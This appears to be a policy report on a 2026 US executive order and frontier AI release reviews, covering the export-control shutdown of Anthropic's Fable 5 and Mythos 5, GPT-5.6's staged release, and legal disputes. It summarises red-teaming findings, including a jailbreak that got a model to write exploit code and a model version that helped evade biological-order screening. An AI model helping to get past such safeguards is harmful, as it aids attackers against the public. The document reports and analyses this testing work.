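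Section 3(b)(iii) lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. The Federal Register text says this is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It doesn't specify who may apply, how many partners a model can have, how long their early access lasts, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree. WilmerHale's alert calls the partners "government-selected", although the order describes developers and the government selecting them together.

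Before the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had run their own early-access programmes, called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating who could have the latest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve the early-access partners for future releases. A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approved releases at all. Both accounts could be true, because the government can let a company choose its release date and still decide who gets early access.

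Accounts of GPT-5.6's limited release in June differ in the same way. OpenAI wrote that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that it only informed officials. O'Brien reported that only customers the administration approved could use the model, and *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) described the government approving access customer by customer.

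### The 28 withheld messages

The best evidence on early access is the index that the government produced on October 30 in Protect Democracy's lawsuit. It lists 28 records dated from June 25 to September 17, which Bot Mutiny describes as emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI labs. The records identify the trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that it received through ONCD for national security purposes.

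This suggests that a lab sends ONCD a list of customers, officials decide which are acceptable, and someone in the government writes back with the names. The process is partly collaborative, since the lab chooses whom to propose. But if "cleared" has its usual meaning, the government has the final say, and the stronger press accounts were right. The index doesn't show how often officials turned a customer down, and they may have accepted nearly every name.

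Early access under the order is meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, but few rural hospitals or local utilities are likely to be important customers of a frontier lab. Partners chosen from customer lists will therefore seldom include the organisations with the weakest defences, unless the labs or officials add others. Those organisations could still benefit indirectly if a large software company uses its early access to repair a program they all run.

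ONCD also has a larger part in this than the order suggests. The order makes its director only a channel for consultation, but ONCD was the office that received the customer lists. The records may make ONCD look slightly more important than it was, because Protect Democracy didn't ask the NSA or CISA for theirs.

The first message is dated June 25, 36 days before the date on the finished framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules. This wasn't necessarily improper, because the order was already in force and directed agencies to design a joint process, but the early decisions must have rested on interim practice or case-by-case judgment. Officials may have written this existing practice into the framework. If so, the companies that dealt with them in June and July helped shape the rules for later companies.

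The description of the June models as "covered" is also odd, because the agencies had until August 1 to develop the test and the threshold for designating models. The director may have made some early designations, or the lawyers who compiled the index in October may have used the word loosely for any model under review.

The Commerce letter may belong to a different process. Commerce restricted Mythos 5 under export controls on June 12, and two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to give the model to a small group. A letter naming the permitted recipients would fit the description in the index, but Anthropic would have received it under a binding restriction rather than the voluntary framework.

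The 28 messages average about one every three days, which suggests that officials cleared partners in batches, or for several models, though the numbers of partners and labs are not public. It is also unclear how many of the messages came after July 31. That count would help show whether the finished framework changed anything. The last date probably reflects when the agencies did their search, so clearances may well have continued through the autumn.

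### Rival customers

Neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access is valuable because a bank can repair its systems before criminals have an equally good model, and a security company can offer customers a service that finds flaws its competitors will miss. Because the models are general-purpose, a partner may also be able to use one for ordinary programming or research, unless the terms of access forbid it.

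If officials clear only one of two competing security firms for early access and the partner stage lasts 60 days, the other firm gets the model two months later. It doesn't know why it was left out, can't appeal under the order, and may not know that its rival is a partner. Susie Wiles had said in May that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers, but an article published after the signing was titled *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*.

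The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that without public rules, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The scenario is hypothetical, and neither committee does much to protect critical infrastructure. But the order's other purpose, "secure innovation", is vague enough to cover almost anyone.

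Leaving the choice to the labs would not make it neutral. CNBC noted that the labs' own programmes had often included major enterprise customers, whom labs have strong reason to please. Officials could correct this by insisting that a few water companies and small hospitals be included. They could also publish the criteria but keep the names secret, which would protect the customer lists and still let a rejected company see which criteria it failed to meet. Officials may already be insisting on smaller organisations without outsiders knowing. If they aren't, the government hasn't explained why, nor has it explained why it doesn't publish the criteria.

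### Allied governments

The order doesn't require trusted partners to be American. In August, Axios reported it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify under the framework. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond to several requests for comment. In mid-October, Conner still counted foreign access among the open questions, asking whether the framework stops models from being shared with other governments.

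These are separate questions, and Britain has a stake in both. It might want early access to a model to protect its hospitals and banks, which would make it a partner like any other. But AISI also tests models, and evaluated Mythos and GPT-5.5 in the spring. If AISI counts as one of the "other trusted partners", it has to wait until the American review is over; otherwise, a developer could presumably let both governments test at the same time. An industry source raised this question in May, but the signed order does not resolve it.

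The order does not forbid a developer from showing its model to an allied government. Its nondisclosure terms apply to the access the US government receives. The framework may add its own restriction, and a company that wanted to stay on good terms with US officials would probably ask them first anyway.

*The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, reports that the companies and agencies that first regained access to Mythos 5 in June were all from the United States. The earlier restriction had excluded every foreign national, including foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in partner countries. By July, Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to a broader group that would include international partners. It is not clear whether that group included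 governments.

Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners only in some cases. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI and critical mineral supplies, while the White House was limiting their access to the models.

Security is one reason to limit how many governments get a model early. Each government with a copy is another place from which a spy could steal it, and Washington can't inspect an ally's systems as it can its own. Banks and hospitals in allied countries use much of the same software as American ones, so when an American partner finds a flaw in a common operating system, the repair eventually reaches them too. But an American partner has little reason to examine programs that only a British ministry or a German utility uses, and usually has no access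 to the code. Attackers who later get an equally capable model could find the flaws in those programs first.

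## What happened to the models the government examined

The government used export controls rather than the order for its most forceful intervention in an AI release. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models, and the company switched both off worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back its next models at the government's request. The agencies had not yet finished the framework, so officials had no settled rules to follow in either case.

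### Three days on the market

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but questions on certain topics, including cybersecurity and biology, went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that this affected under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies in Project Glasswing.

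In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the release date several times and officials did not object.

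On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to complain about Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Weeks of testing before launch had not settled whether officials would accept the model after its release.

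### The shutdown

Administration officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. Anthropic said the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

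Protect Democracy's court filing instead describes the 90 minutes as the time BIS gave Anthropic to comply with the directive. Axios' version looks more likely, because a 90-minute limit that started with the letter would have run out shortly before 7 p.m., about three hours before the shutdown.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a Commerce licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.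 Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the ban an unprecedented use of export control laws, and it is disputed whether those laws allow it.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

In the letter, Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The administration publicly explained them by saying that hostile actors might jailbreak the models and use them for attacks, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

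The government may have had a further reason for the ban. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that officials were concerned about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. That concern would explain a ban based on nationality better than the jailbreak does, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. But export controls may also have been the quickest legal tool that Commerce had.

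Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that the finding was minor. The company uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look harmful. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too, so that a user who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places Amazon's method within this safety margin.

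Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, attackers could have done everything in Amazon's report without Fable 5.

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed out of proportion to the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. An Amazon spokesperson would not discuss the company's conversations with officials.

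Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence about the flaws in the report, but it doesn't fully answer the officials' worry about what a more determined person could do by the same route. A few easy examples can't rule out worse results. However, Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, and it pointed out in its June 12 statement that if officials would withdraw a model over any jailbreak, no developer could release one. An administration official told Axios that the government was not treating other models as threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, the same jailbreak matters more in a stronger model.

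### The return of the two models

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. On Friday, June 26, Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company could give the model to "certain trusted partners". An annex to the letter listed more than 100 American companies and government agencies. According to Semafor, these organizations and Anthropic no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Lutnick mentioned no change for Fable 5.

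This order of events makes sense if officials cared most about who had the model, since Commerce could check a list of institutions but not the general public. The list was probably shorter than before. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June.

Lutnick's letter also called the two models the "Covered Models", perhaps meaning only the models covered by the letter. So the phrase "covered model", which the October index of withheld records uses for messages sent in June, may come from Commerce's correspondence.

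Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safeguard for Fable 5, a classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday programming. Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that were in place when Commerce imposed the controls.

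The company also promised to give officials earlier access to any model that substantially advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It would assign engineers to help officials test both, report serious jailbreaks to the government quickly, and provide computing power for official tests. It is unclear whether the new classifier or these promises did more to satisfy Lutnick.

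To avoid another argument about how bad a jailbreak is, Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score very low on the first criterion. It might score high on the last, because it amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. The result would depend on how much weight each criterion gets, and companies and officials could disagree about that just as they disagreed in June.

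### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with officials since before the Anthropic shutdown, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved customers. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

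The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the model had adequate safeguards. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* mentions another reported aim, to give US intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

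The comparison with Mythos was fair on at least some tests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while producing a third as much output. When OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself.

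OpenAI also held back the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. Terra's general performance was close to that of GPT-5.5, which the public could already use, so capability alone is a weak explanation for the delay. OpenAI did find that all three versions got much better at hacking tasks when given more time to reason, and it may have preferred to launch them together.

The preview began on June 26, the same day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. The preview was smaller, with around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI did not name them. The company said it had agreed to the limits because they were the fastest way to a broad release, but that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept good tools from defenders and others.

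CAISI did the testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. OpenAI announced late on July 7 that it would launch all three versions publicly on July 9. In the meantime, it widened the preview to users around the world, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed or received permission.

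OpenAI released the model to the public 13 days after the preview began. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff beforehand that he hoped to release it a "couple of weeks later", so the tests apparently found nothing serious enough to delay the release. Axios' account of the testing mentions no change to the model or its safeguards, though OpenAI had planned to keep adjusting the safeguards during the preview.

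### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber

Google's case is much less clear. On July 21 it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model trained specifically to find and repair software flaws. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) says that only governments and trusted partners would have access at first, through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. It gives the model's "dual-use nature" as the reason, meaning the model could help attackers as well as defenders.

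Forlini reported that Google said it had also made the model available to the US government before release. But Popa and Flynn do not mention a government review, and neither does Google's other announcement from that day, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*. The government may have tested the model, or an agency may have been one of its first customers. Neither would show that officials asked Google to restrict the model, and Google presented the restriction as its own decision.

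The restriction looks sensible given what the model could do. In two hours, it found serious flaws in Google's cloud services and wrote a reliable attack that got past standard protections. CodeMender competed with much larger models on a benchmark of real software flaws when it could call the model up to five times per report. A small specialist model like this fits awkwardly into the framework as Axios described it, because it can be dangerous at one task without being state of the art in general.

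### Releases after the framework

Of the later cases, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the most direct evidence of government testing. Google announced it on October 28 and gave it first to some security teams through its *Fairwind Program*, which provides early access for defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, reports that Google said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Google made the model generally available on November 10, after another 13-day wait, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

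A software directory is a weak source for this, and Google's reported wording doesn't establish that the government asked for the limited release. The "voluntary process" could mean the framework or the testing agreement that Google DeepMind signed with CAISI in May. If Google meant the framework, and testing was still going on when the first security teams got Carbon, the review and the partner stage overlapped, contrary to the sequence in the order.

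Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and version 5.2 of both on November 9. Both times, Fable was open to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users. The *System Card* for the September models, Anthropic's report on their testing, states that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on its cybersecurity tests. That seems to meet the condition in the company's June promise, so if Anthropic kept its word, officials probably had early access to the model.

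In June, organisations had to be on a list attached to a letter from the Commerce Secretary to get Mythos. Now those doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Officials may still check the names, but applying to the company is at least a more ordinary way to get access.

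OpenAI began a phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*. Companies were already staging releases before the order, so a phased rollout isn't evidence of a government request. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17.

Both Astra models would probably exceed the NSA's secret threshold. AISI tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had tried to make secure, with no deliberately planted way in. With the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off, both broke in. AISI published the results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on December 1, two weeks after the newer model's release.

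SecureBio, a group that works on biological risks, describes its private review of GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The review gives an idea of what a month of testing can achieve. SecureBio got access on October 26, 22 days before the public release, and reported its first findings on October 30. With one layer of safeguards turned off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them all along, so the change strengthened a second line of defence.

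### The cases compared

Only Fable 5's safeguards are known to have changed because of the government's involvement. They changed after release, under a binding export restriction, to address a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. The change is therefore poor evidence of how well the voluntary review works.

| Model | Access | Reported US government role | Before the framework's July 31 date? |
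|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public June 9–12; offline until July 1 | Tested it before launch, then restricted it over a jailbreak; worked on a new classifier | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners June 9–12; more than 100 US institutions from June 26 | Same restriction; approved the institutions | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 | Around 20 organisations from June 26; public July 9 | Asked for the limit because of "Mythos-like" capability; CAISI tested it | Yes |
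| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Announced July 21 for governments and trusted partners | Early access, according to Forlini; purpose unclear | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Fable public and Mythos for vetted users, from early September | Early access likely under Anthropic's June promise | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Phased rollout from September 3 | Not established | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Security teams from October 28; public November 10 | Voluntary testing, according to TrustList | No |
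| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable public and Mythos by application, from November 9 | Early access likely if the model met the terms of the June promise | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Public November 17 | Not established | No |

Release dates can't show how much the reviews have delayed developers. A company could give officials a model a month before announcing it, and the public would see no delay. The 13-day waits for GPT-5.6 and Carbon count only the time between limited and public release. The full delay may have been longer, or close to zero if the company would have started with a limited release anyway.

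The cases also include only models that were eventually released. If a developer dropped or weakened a model after seeing the government's results, outsiders would probably never hear of it, yet prompting such decisions could be the review's most useful effect.

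## Whether the framework is voluntary, and what legal authority stands behind it

Under section 3(c) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new AI models. This is a rule of construction, an instruction on how to read the rest of a text. It stops officials from claiming that section 3 gives them the power to block a release.

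The clause doesn't stop agencies from using powers they already have. It covers only "this section", and section 5(a) leaves intact any authority that Congress has given them, including export control. The Center for American Progress calls the June restrictions on Anthropic's models a "stark contradiction" to the order. That is a fair political criticism, but the Commerce Department didn't breach the order by imposing the restrictions.

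Developers can't enforce section 3(c), because the order gives them no enforceable rights. If officials punished a developer for refusing a review, the developer would have to argue in court that no statute allowed the punishment. Section 3(c) would help only as evidence that the president had not claimed the power to punish refusals.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the clause as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but points out that the same section sets up much of what a mandatory system would need, most importantly a government test for dangerous models. Both points seem right. Even with a working test, officials would need a law to make anyone take it.

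### How export controls could reach a hosted model

The law that Commerce used in June is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS applies through the Export Administration Regulations. For these rules to restrict a model, three things have to be true:

1. The model, or something it produces, is a controlled item. The rules cover physical goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item.
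2. Someone exports it. Sending it abroad counts, and so does releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which is known as a "deemed export".
3. The export needs a licence. BIS can put an item on a public control list, or it can send one company an "is informed" letter that imposes the requirement immediately.

The third step was the most familiar. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The first two steps are harder when a model runs on its developer's servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein separated three things that Commerce might be controlling: the model's weights (its trained parameters), its dangerous outputs, and any access to it.

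Suppose a customer in Toronto sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia. Suppose also that a Canadian engineer without US permanent residence works on the same model in San Francisco and can access its weights.

| What Commerce controls | Customer in Toronto | Engineer in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No export, because the weights stay on the server | Deemed export |
| Dangerous outputs | Export if the answer contains controlled information | Deemed export if the answer contains controlled information |
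| Any access | Export | Deemed export |

Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export law, but controlling them would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have shut out foreign employees, possibly including some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Controlling outputs would be narrower and would depend on how well the developer's filters worked. Only the third option matches what Commerce ordered, but it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

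### Whether the June restriction was lawful

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited two legal grounds in the June 12 letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

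The second ground is a rule about Russian and Chinese military intelligence. The law firm found a factual basis for using it, given the models' reported hacking abilities, but knew of no precedent for using it to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Treating use of a hosted model as an export was also new. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Critics take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence for that view, but one chamber's vote doesn't settle what existing law means.

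Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the likely arguments for Commerce. The best one is that access to a model might amount to releasing its technology if someone can extract that technology by asking enough questions, which is known as distillation. The essay replies that BIS does not treat "theoretical or potential access" as a release. BIS also leaves object code, the machine-readable form of a program, out of the deemed-export rule, although a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make access to a chatbot one.

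The same essay suggests that Anthropic could defend itself by citing an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This defence looks weaker, because if using Fable 5 through a website doesn't transfer the software, then putting it on the market for three days didn't disseminate it either.

Other laws fit no better. The president has emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

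Defenders of the restriction rely more on the purpose of export law than on its definitions. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's case that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that when officials think a jailbreak could give foreigners a cyberweapon, it is cautious to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a short emergency pause, but it doesn't show that the statute allowed the pause.

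House members also questioned Commerce about its legal authorities and the interagency process in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). At a July hearing, BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

Before Lutnick's letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". Later analysts, who had access to the letter, are more doubtful. The government probably has the power to control a model's weights. Its claim to control every foreigner's use of a hosted model is much weaker, and no court has ruled on it.

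### Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States

The one known lawsuit against the directive ended before a judge could decide the question. Legion LegalTech, the small legal-software company, was a paying Anthropic customer, and all of Legion's software developers except its chief executive are based in Canada. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23 and asked for a preliminary injunction. Legion argued that the directive exceeded both the 2018 act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government withdrew the directive a week later, and Legion voluntarily dismissed the case, according to a later sworn statement by its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock.

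The dismissal left the legal question unresolved. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could send another letter based on the same legal theory. A restriction that lasts under three weeks is likely to end before a court rules on the merits, so the theory could go untested for a long time.

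### The argument that this is licensing in practice

Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in Lawfare in October. He argues more fully for the think tank that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. People with quite different politics had made a similar claim earlier. On June 26, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as setting up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

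Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The government can take a model off the market using powers outside the order.
2. It has shown that it will use them against a developer that refuses a request.
3. Other developers know this and expect that declining a review could bring the same treatment.
4. The likely cost of declining is higher than the cost of a review.
5. So developers take part because of the threat, and their consent is not free.

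The first step holds even if the June directive was unlawful. Anthropic took its models down within hours, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. A developer that expects to win in court after a year still loses a year of offering the model, and will have replaced it by the time it wins.

The second step rests mainly on the Anthropic case, and David Sacks's own account supports it. In his telling, as Rozenshtein summarizes it, the administration asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and reluctantly issued a binding order under export controls after Anthropic refused. Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was.

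The earlier Pentagon dispute makes the threat look more credible, because there too the government punished Anthropic after it refused to do what officials wanted. The *Anthropic v. DoW Summary Judgment Order* (2026) recounts how Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth publicly barred the company from working with the government or its defence contractors. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

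Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported a federal judge's ruling for Anthropic in August. A narrower case, over a different rule the Pentagon was using against the company, was still pending in an appeals court in Washington. Other developers could conclude that a court might help them, but that the fight could take months.

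The third step is about what developers believe, and the evidence for it is weaker. Conner is certain that OpenAI "took note" of Anthropic's treatment when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise describes OpenAI as acting "under pressure". OpenAI itself called it a "request". Its talks with officials had begun before the Anthropic shutdown, so the limit may have been under discussion anyway. Still, Sam Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI plainly would have preferred not to limit the release, but companies often make unwanted concessions to important regulators and customers without being threatened.

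### What declining might cost

Whether the fourth step holds depends on how long a review would delay a launch, and on how likely and how long a shutdown would be. Suppose a review would delay a launch by nine days, and declining it would risk a 19-day shutdown like Fable 5's. If a day offline is as bad for the developer as a day of delay, declining is the worse choice only when the chance of a shutdown is above 47% (9 ÷ 19), which would require a very strong threat.

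A day offline probably costs much more than a day of delay, though, because customers have already built products on the model. Rothrock had four large projects under way when his access to Fable 5 stopped, and he says changing models midway sets development back by weeks. If each day offline costs five times as much as a day of delay, the chance of retaliation needed to make review look like the safer choice falls to about 9% (9 ÷ 95). The threat of criminal penalties or lost federal contracts would lower it further.

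Law firms have mostly advised clients about what they might gain by taking part. A&O Shearman told companies to engage "proactively" to be well placed for trusted-partner status, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. On June 3, before the government had restricted anything, Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) more cautiously suggested in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that developers consider "whether and how to engage". By the end of the month, Mayer Brown was warning that any company selling AI-driven cloud products could face the same treatment as Anthropic if BIS extended its reasoning. Mayer Brown linked this risk to BIS's reading of the law and not to refusing a review, but a client could easily link it to refusal as well.

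### The replies

No developer is known to have declined a review, so the absence of known penalties for declining is weak evidence that the framework is voluntary. Developers might all take part because they fear punishment or because they like the reviews, and in either case officials would have nobody to punish. The lack of penalties will remain weak evidence until a company refuses.

The Anthropic case is also an imperfect example of the threat. The framework did not exist yet, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before launch. It later refused a request to withdraw a model already on sale. The case therefore shows that officials may act against a developer that turns them down, but not that they would act against one that stayed out of the reviews. It even weakens the incentive to join, since cooperating before launch did not protect Anthropic afterwards.

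However, Commerce did get commitments about future models before it let Mythos 5 return. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote in the June 26 letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not elaborate. Anthropic made this promise about releases while it needed the department's permission to serve its own customers, so the promise looks a lot like a licence condition. This is the best piece of evidence for Conner's view, though it concerns one company under a binding restriction.

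Another reply is that developers want the testing. Government testers can spot dangers a company has missed, and a company that has had a review can point to it if something later goes wrong. OpenAI has called for mandatory evaluations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued days before the shutdown that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". These positions make it harder to believe that the companies join only out of fear, although supporting a power to block models under clear rules doesn't mean accepting informal control without them.

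The article on the "chokepoint state" raises the opposite concern from coercion, arguing that the leading developers gain from a partnership that lets them "borrow the legitimacy of the state" and keep smaller competitors out. The framework could coerce some companies and benefit others, or do each to the same company in different months. OpenAI may have welcomed the framework in principle and resented the limit on GPT-5.6.

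The White House denies that any of this is oversight. In a social media post quoted by Daily and colleagues, it said it was not overseeing AI models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". That post is from around the signing, so it doesn't cover what Commerce did on June 12. The later denials, that companies decide on their own releases, are more relevant, but they are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

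The order itself does not require a licence. Section 3 imposes no duty on developers, and section 3(c) rules out reading one into it. But most critics are talking about the order combined with export controls, informal requests and the Anthropic precedent, and section 3(c) doesn't cover those other parts.

The phrase "shadow AI policy", which Axios' *AI+ Government* used for case-by-case interventions without clear rules, seems more accurate than "licensing". A licensing system normally has published criteria, an application, a decision and some way to appeal, and outsiders can see none of these here. This could be worse for a developer than licensing, since a licence holder at least knows what is allowed. The framework may be voluntary for a developer with little to fear from Washington and much less so for one with models like Mythos, a government contract or a history of quarrels with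 the administration.

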